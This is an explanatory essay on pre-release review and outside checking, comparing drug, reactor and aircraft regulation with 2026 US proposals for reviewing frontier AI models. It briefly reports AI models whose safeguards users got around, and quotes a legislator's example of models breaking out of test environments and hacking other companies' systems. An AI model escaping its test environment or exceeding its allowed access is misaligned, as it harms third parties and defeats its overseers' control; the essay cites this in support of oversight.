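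In October 1962 Congress replaced the waiting period with prior approval, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. The company also had to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked, a requirement unrelated to what had gone wrong with thalidomide. The amendments also tightened the rules on experiments, since the American victims had mostly been exposed through the supposed research. Today a company must notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people, then wait 30 days, and may begin if the FDA does not object. American law therefore combines a waiting period for trials, which involve fewer people under supervision, with prior approval for sale.

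### What the 1962 law cost

In "An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation" (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how this change affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced about 41 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman projected forward the earlier relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the market. The projection stayed at around the old level, so he attributed nearly all of the fall to the new law.

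He then asked what patients had gained. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs were useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, and their sales would have fallen. He saw little sign of this. He estimated the net loss to consumers as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on everything they spent on prescription drugs.

Peltzman was right to count drugs that never appeared, because nobody campaigns for a medicine that was never developed. But he assumed that nothing else changed in 1962. Companies elsewhere were also finding new drugs harder to discover, and thalidomide had presumably made companies more cautious whatever the law required. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas improved the comparison in 1978 by adding Britain, which regulated drugs more lightly. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during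 the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly halved the productivity of drug research, which is still a large loss but much less than the whole decline.

The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, and expert panels reviewed the evidence for them. By 1984 the FDA had considered more than 3,400 products and judged 1,051 of them, about three in ten, not effective. Some of these had been on sale for decades, which weakens the claim that doctors could weed out useless drugs by themselves.

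### Trading fees for deadlines

By the late 1980s the FDA was taking more than two years to decide on new drugs, and people with AIDS were protesting outside the agency. Drug companies wanted faster reviews too, and the FDA said it needed more reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with their applications and the FDA commits to review deadlines. Its original goals were to act on 90 percent of applications within 12 months, or within six months for drugs that appeared to be an important advance. The 12-month goal later fell to 10 months.

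If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still needs approval before it can be sold. The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence. The pressure to meet deadlines is political, because the law expires every five years and the FDA has to negotiate new goals with the industry before Congress renews it.

The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The money probably explains much of this, because the FDA hired hundreds of additional reviewers. Adding reviewers can shorten a review without making it worse.

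In "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined whether the deadlines themselves caused harm. They found that, after the 1992 law, FDA approvals of new drugs clustered in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared what later happened to drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with what happened to those approved at any other time.

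| Later event | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 1 percent of the other drugs had to leave the market, an odds ratio of 5.5 implies that about 5 percent of those approved just before a deadline did. Because withdrawals are rare, the confidence interval is very wide, running from just over 1 percent to about 22 percent with the same baseline. The study is therefore much better evidence that a difference existed than of its size.

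That July, Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA wrote to the journal that Carpenter's team had misclassified some drugs, and that with corrected data they found no statistically significant difference. There were so few withdrawals in total that reclassifying two or three drugs can change the result. Carpenter and his co-authors accepted some corrections but replied that their main finding still held. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because deadlines leave less time for the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers settle the remaining doubts and decide what to warn doctors about.

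Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would end up near the deadline even without pressure. This can't fully explain the effect, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too. The deadline effect seems likely to be real, though a careful reader of the 2008 exchange could reasonably remain unsure.

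Even if deadlines do make some reviews worse, the law as a whole may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 years. Extra reviewers can speed up every review even if a fixed deadline harms the quality of a few. A similar law could keep the funding for extra reviewers but make the deadline more flexible, for example by letting reviewers extend it once if they publicly explain the unresolved question.

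### Deadlines for reactors

In Executive Order 14300, President Trump gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to reach a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year on an application to keep an existing one running. If the NRC misses a deadline, it doesn't have to approve the application, but it loses money because the order caps the hourly fees it can collect from the applicant. The order also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules, including those for reviewing applications.

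The best argument for these limits is that the NRC can often meet them. It finished its technical review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, after planning for 27. A company that knows when it will get an answer can book suppliers and raise money more easily. Even a clear refusal is better for everyone after 18 months than after four years.

But the limit applies to reactors "of any type". A copy of a light-water plant that the NRC has already licensed gets as much time as a molten-salt reactor that nobody has operated commercially. Eighteen months may well be too long for the copy, but reviewers of a new design may find their most important questions only after a year of reading, when the drug evidence suggests a deadline does the most damage. A reactor is also harder to correct than a drug. The FDA can take a medicine off the market within days, but a utility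 that finds a flaw in a finished containment building may have to spend years and billions of dollars on repairs.

The order also called for simpler public hearings. Some of the existing procedure is hard to defend, since the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing before the NRC permits construction of a power reactor, even if nobody has objected. The commission can shorten these hearings by rule, but only Congress can abolish the requirement. Two Republican and two Democratic senators have proposed changes in the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, an amendment with one section on updating nuclear hearing procedures and another on which nuclear facilities should be subject to deadlines.

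Contested hearings can be slow, and opponents sometimes use them mainly to delay a plant. But they are also one of the few occasions when outsiders can question the regulator's own experts under oath. The public learned through such questioning in 1972 that AEC specialists doubted the emergency cooling system. Limiting repetitive objections would do little harm, but stopping people from questioning NRC staff could hide the kind of disagreement that a rushed review produces.

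The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside panel that the order cut to its legal minimum, has a history that bears on this too. In 1956 the committee told the AEC that it did not have enough information to be confident in the safety of Fermi 1, a breeder reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC kept the advice from the public and issued the construction permit anyway. Congress was angry enough to write the committee into law the next year and require it to publish its reports on reactor applications. Fermi 1 partly melted in 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. (No one was hurt, and the committee had not predicted that particular fault.)

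Under the order, the panel should concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". That is sensible for routine renewals, where a dozen senior engineers can add little. But someone has to decide what counts as novel before the panel looks at it, and if that person is an NRC manager with a deadline, they have a reason to find that an application raises nothing new. Letting the panel choose its own cases would avoid this problem and keep most of the time savings.

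The NRC licenses too few reactors for anyone to repeat Carpenter's study on them. Outsiders could still get an early warning from a sharp rise in the share of approvals it issues just before the 18-month limit, or in the number of safety questions it postpones from the construction permit to the operating licence.

### How the United States reviewed AI models in 2026

American review of AI models has moved from a voluntary waiting period towards something close to prior approval, in about four months and without a new law.

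On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Two members of Congress described it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as a call for developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. On paper, then, only developers that chose to take part would give notice and wait up to 30 days before releasing a model.

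Within two weeks the government had used a much stronger power. Mills writes that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic then said it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. American customers lost access too, even though the controls were about exports. A company that sells a model over the internet probably cannot check quickly which users are foreign.

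This was in effect a recall, and it shows that a developer can withdraw a model almost at once when the model runs only on the developer's computers. That is an argument for relying less on approval in advance. The recall would not have worked if Anthropic had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone could have kept a copy. A recall also cannot undo what users have already done with a model.

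Export licensing lets officials decide who gets a model as well as whether it is available. They can grant a licence for one customer and refuse it for another, or approve sales to an ally's companies but not to its government. Congress wrote export law to keep sensitive goods from foreign adversaries, so the law is poorly suited to a model whose main danger is that an American might misuse it or that it might do damage by itself.

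By October the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A developer in this position can't know who carries the burden of proof. The June order left the decision to release with the company. But officials might send another export-control letter if a company releases a model against their wishes, so it has good reason to wait for their agreement even after the 30 days have passed. Without a public standard, this is in some ways worse than ordinary licensing. A drug company that the FDA turns down receives a list of deficiencies and can ask for a hearing, while a model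 developer may just get a phone call. Officials can also be lenient with a company they like without anyone outside noticing.

The government could publish which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts and what grounds officials may use to object, while keeping its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. Researchers would need the dates and outcomes of reviews to check whether reviewers rush their decisions as the 30th day approaches. Carpenter and his colleagues could study the FDA only because its approval dates and later safety warnings were public.

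AI reviewers will probably face stronger commercial pressure than the FDA does. If a model leads the market for six months before a rival overtakes it, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time. A 10-month drug review takes up about a fourteenth of 12 years of patent protection.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had three main proposals for putting pre-release review into law by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what a developer needs before it can release a model.

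| Bill | Who tests the models | Government's power | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a release | The developer can apparently release a model that meets the standards |
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | The developer can release the model |

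Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug approval. He introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and his co-authors think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Even a developer that dislikes licensing would be better off with that, provided the law came with published criteria and a way to appeal. But a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up every model, including the harmless ones.

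The FRONTIER Act would place the burden of justifying a suspension on the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the longer draft it came from, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

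These limits protect companies from an official who acts on a rumour or a grudge. They also favour release when the risks are uncertain. A secretary who suspected that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but had only inconclusive test results, might be unable to show that the danger was imminent. If the secretary used one order of each kind in turn, the restrictions would lapse after at most 135 days, even if nobody had fixed the model.

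The July bill also made this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A law that grants a new power can therefore take away an older one. Officials who wanted to repeat the June export order might have to give a different reason for it, and it is unclear how a court would respond. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated and Politico published in October could also make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He considered the draft much weaker than FRONTIER.

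Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, without Obernolte as a formal partner. The July version would have prevented states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

SAFE AI, which they consider the strongest of the three, is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. A developer's own use of a model can be dangerous. Jacobs gave the example of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan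 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A review that begins only when a company wants to sell a model would miss that danger, much as the 1938 drug law missed the thalidomide tablets that doctors handed out as research.

The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim's team reads this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No drug regulator has a comparable power, since the FDA judges one product at a time and cannot limit how quickly the whole field advances. The power would be useful if the main danger comes from AI systems that improve their successors faster than anyone can test them. But it would be much harder to use well, because CAISI would first need a reliable measure of capability growth.

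Any of these bills would depend on the regulator's ability to do the work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about another proposed release gate, which would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with each new model. Under MONITOR, a staff shortage would delay releases, so companies would press Congress to fix it, much as they would press a president to fill vacancies on a licensing commission. Under FRONTIER, a shortage would mean that no one stopped dangerous models from being released, and the problem might not become apparent until after an accident.

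Hashim considers timing SAFE AI's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in April 2027, they would begin in October 2028. The delay gives CAISI time to write standards and hire evaluators, and a shorter one might produce bad rules. Congress could reduce the gap by requiring notice and a 30-day wait from the start, then moving to full testing when the evaluators are ready. Congress will have to start over on the bill anyway, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

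## Deciding who does the checking

The bills in Congress differ on who should test frontier models. Two would rely on independent organisations, and the third would put government evaluators inside the companies. Regulators of older technologies have faced the same choice, and few of them check everything themselves. In March 2019, soon after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the acting head of the FAA told senators that certifying aircraft without help from manufacturers' staff would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Expertise is also a problem, because the people who best understand a new design usually work for the company that made it.

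A government can send its own inspectors, delegate checks to company staff, rely on an industry-run body, or have companies pay outside auditors.

| Checker | Information within reach | Incentive | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Whatever the law lets them demand, though they have time for only a sample | To avoid blame for accidents, and sometimes for delays | Too few specialists to understand a new design |
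| Company staff acting for the regulator | Nearly everything, while the work is going on | To keep an employer happy that wants approval | Problems stay inside the company |
| Industry body | Whatever members share, which can be a lot | To protect the industry's reputation without upsetting the members who fund it | Leniency and secrecy |
| Paid outside auditors | What the client shows them, unless the law gives them more | To be hired again next year | Reports that are too favourable |

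Many industries use more than one kind of checker. American nuclear plants have full-time NRC inspectors on site, and teams drawn largely from other plants also visit about every two years.

### How the FAA delegated its work to Boeing

A regulator can delegate part of the checking to the regulated company's own staff, as the FAA has done for decades. The agency originally appointed individual engineers at manufacturers and dealt with them directly. From 2009 it let Boeing run a unit for this work and choose and manage its members. These employees checked designs against FAA rules and signed documents on the agency's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

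The system had a good record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, notes that only one passenger had died on an American airline in more than ten years. Delegation can work, at least when aircraft are fairly similar to earlier ones.

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure from a new Airbus, the A320neo. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the new aircraft without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Anyone at Boeing who drew attention to a new system was therefore putting a lot of money at risk.

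### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would still handle like its predecessors. MCAS pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

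The first version acted only when it received two signals together, a strong g-force and a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The two occur together in a tight turn at high speed. This version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to correct a similar problem at low speed. It removed the requirement for a strong g-force, which does not occur in slow flight. It also raised the limit on each stabiliser movement to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. MCAS now depended on a single reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again after five seconds. The stabiliser could move a little less than 5 degrees nose-down, so two activations without correction could move it as far as it could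 go.

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target covers only catastrophic failures. A "hazardous" failure may happen up to once in 10 million flight hours, and a "major" one up to once in 100,000. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres, and kept those ratings when it made the system more powerful. The standard therefore allowed this failure in normal flight 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on one sensor, because the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

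The ratings depended on pilots reacting quickly, and federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. But *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot who faced an unintended activation in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to it, and judged the result "catastrophic". Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, but the evidence on this point is Boeing's own paperwork. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the test, and no rule required it to.

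### What the FAA did not know

The FAA missed other information too. In 2013, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, partly to avoid closer review and more pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In 2016 another employee in that role asked about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later brought both aircraft down. Colleagues did not investigate properly, and the concerns never reached the FAA. Boeing also kept delivering aircraft after learning that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of them.

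Some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Pilots' manuals left MCAS out.

These failures would have been easier to catch if more people at the FAA had understood the design. The international panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the project, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived such pressure.

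### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty replacement sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Their log entry did not mention that they had cut the power. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

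Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, although the FAA's own analysts estimated in December that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people aboard died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

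It is hard to say how much of this was due to delegation. If FAA engineers had kept the MCAS review, they would still have lacked the simulator result and might have accepted Boeing's rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether delegation is a good idea. It found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, and that this rule worked for individual changes but not for their cumulative effects. An inspector who only compares each part with a rule can miss a danger that comes from how the parts interact, whether the inspector works for the regulator or the manufacturer.

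But delegation removed a chance to catch the mistake. At least one person authorized to act for the FAA had noticed the relevant problems two years before the first crash, and that person reported to managers at Boeing.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's return

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review the assumptions about pilots' reactions behind a critical design feature before it delegates the feature's approval. It must also approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with their work.

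In February 2024, an expert panel required by law found that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in ways that made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. FAA approval does not remove the company's control over engineers' pay.

A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The accident showed that Boeing's own quality checks could miss something simple, although it was not a direct test of the rules on approving designs because the fault was in manufacturing. The FAA capped production of the MAX and put more inspectors in the factories.

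In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates confirm that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA now issue the certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA says its inspectors can use the time they save to watch aircraft being built.

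The alternating weeks also let the FAA compare its staff's findings with those of Boeing's staff. The same factories build the aircraft in both weeks, so the two groups should find defects at about the same rate. If Boeing's staff consistently find fewer, the FAA will know that it gave the power back too soon. AI regulators could likewise test some models themselves and compare their results with the developer's.

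### Why peer inspection worked in nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends a team of experienced nuclear staff, many on loan from other utilities, to spend about two weeks watching how a plant runs. The team then discusses its findings with the plant's managers, and INPO gives the plant a grade.

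INPO could easily have become a club that approved of its own members, and *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why it mostly did not. After Three Mile Island, utility executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry, so one badly run plant threatened every company. INPO used this shared concern to put pressure on poor performers. It presented the grades at an annual meeting of chief executives, where the head of a company with poor grades had to face colleagues who had seen them. Poor grades could also cost a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the grades when it set premiums.

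Even so, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix it. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. INPO knew more about the plant's management than the NRC did, but it could not close a reactor. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing.

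INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but prevents the public from judging how strict INPO is. Peer inspectors can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had found the damage.

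AI companies share some of the pressure that made INPO effective. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A disaster at one company would probably lead to restrictions on all of them.

But most utilities of the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could lend engineers to one another without losing customers. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. They also have no common insurer that can charge a careless company more. The biggest difference is that American AI companies have no regulator with clear legal power to shut them down for poor safety practices, although the export order against Anthropic shows that officials can improvise that power.

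### When companies choose and pay their auditors

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of what can go wrong when companies pay for their own checks. The agencies judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, and since the 1970s the bonds' issuers have paid for most ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion on a mortgage security and hire the one that gave the most favourable answer. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

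Shopping around makes things worse even when every checker is honest. Suppose each of three auditors would mistakenly pass an unsafe model 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A company that has to accept whichever auditor it is given gets an unsafe model through 10 percent of the time. If it can try all three and publish only the best result, at least one will pass the model

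1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27 percent of the time.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so we can't tell which change helped most. Also, measuring smoke is much easier than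 measuring whether an AI system is deceptive.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the example of accounting. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he points out that AI developers already have safety frameworks and review committees, but nobody independent confirms that they follow their own procedures. He wants a private board to write the standard and auditors to check companies against it. Accountants set up an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001, under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, they replaced it with a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to firms.

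An independent standard would help, since an auditor without one can only check whether a company did what it had promised, but it is not enough. The United States had an independent board setting accounting standards from 1973, and Enron still collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. In 2002, Congress limited such services and created a new body to inspect auditors. AI auditing will need similar limits and inspections, particularly if the same firms also advise developers on how to pass their audits.

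### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it and the SEC supervises it. Membership is nominally voluntary, but the law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join.

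In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that industry should provide most of the money for the new body and that its board should include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would initially help design the tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret.

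The idea quickly gained support. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. A month earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that the government copy how the FAA supervises aviation, SiliconANGLE reported. If the government does so, it will have to decide, as the FAA did, how much of the checking to delegate to the developers.

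FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a former FINRA head of enforcement thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", but it did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. A consulting firm that works on lawsuits against brokers counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. The consultants had an interest in finding bad brokers, but it is still surprising that FINRA labeled none.

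An AI version of FINRA would be more vulnerable to pressure from its members. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can expel one without losing much of its funding. If six AI developers split the cost of a new body equally, each would provide about 17 percent of its budget, and any of them could threaten to leave while membership was voluntary. Congress could solve this by making the fees compulsory from the start, even if the tests remained voluntary for a while.

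Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory. A board dominated by the companies might never make that decision. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticised the voluntary start. Kahn quotes him as saying that he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a clear plan for making the system mandatory, and adds that he called for independent audits. A date in law would be better than a vague condition, because companies that dislike the tests can always find fault with them.

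The SEC would also be an odd supervisor. The NRC could back up INPO because it had its own reactor engineers and the power to close a plant. The SEC's expertise is in securities, so it would have to take the AI body's word on most technical questions. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* also means that the president can probably fire SEC commissioners at will, which is one reason Gadinis prefers a private board.

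### Five questions about the design

Soon after Hassabis published his plan, three former officials and policy experts identified five unresolved problems with it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The problems are independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

On independence, the paper compares industry funding with the funding of credit-rating agencies. To protect its own independence, FINRA gives public members more board seats than industry members, but public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. The paper therefore proposes that companies pay for shared testing equipment but have no financial role in writing the standards. This division is sensible and resembles what accountants eventually did. It would not protect the evaluators' independence, because they could still hope for a job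 at one of the companies they test.

Access may be more urgent. Outside testers can currently see a model only if its developer agrees, and the confidentiality agreement covers one release at a time. Some have had generous access. Gadinis mentions that METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month with unreleased models at four laboratories in 2026. But a developer can refuse next time, and the MAX case shows that a check is of little use when the company decides which test results to share. An AI evaluator needs a legal right to ask for internal results, including those from tests that went badly.

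The older cases offer less help with national security. An AI evaluator would hold unreleased models from every major developer and might learn how to carry out a dangerous cyberattack, so foreign spies would want to break in. Boeing's certification files at the FAA were valuable too, but nobody could use them as a weapon. But if officials classify the evaluator's findings, the public and allied governments will have to trust an American body paid for by American companies, which foreign governments may be reluctant to do.

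Measurement is a problem for all four kinds of checker. There is no settled way to test a frontier model, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. Boeing's safety ratings for MCAS went out of date this way when the company changed the software without updating them. Rules for AI audits should specify which changes require a new test, such as more training, new tools or permission to act without supervision.

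### The White House accord

The administration later settled on a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

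The accord's layers of oversight are sensible. Boeing's board had no permanent safety committee until after both 737 MAX crashes, so a serious concern had no obvious route to the directors. But none of the accord's layers reports to a regulator, and a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law.

In October Trump put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of AI policy work. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its leaders. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force soon told the companies to report incidents, and it has 120 days for its work.

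The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by that January date, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The list of companies now includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on it in September.

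Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards that the auditor will check. The auditor could help to improve them, but would then be judging its own advice. A company could also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date by which the auditors must finish.

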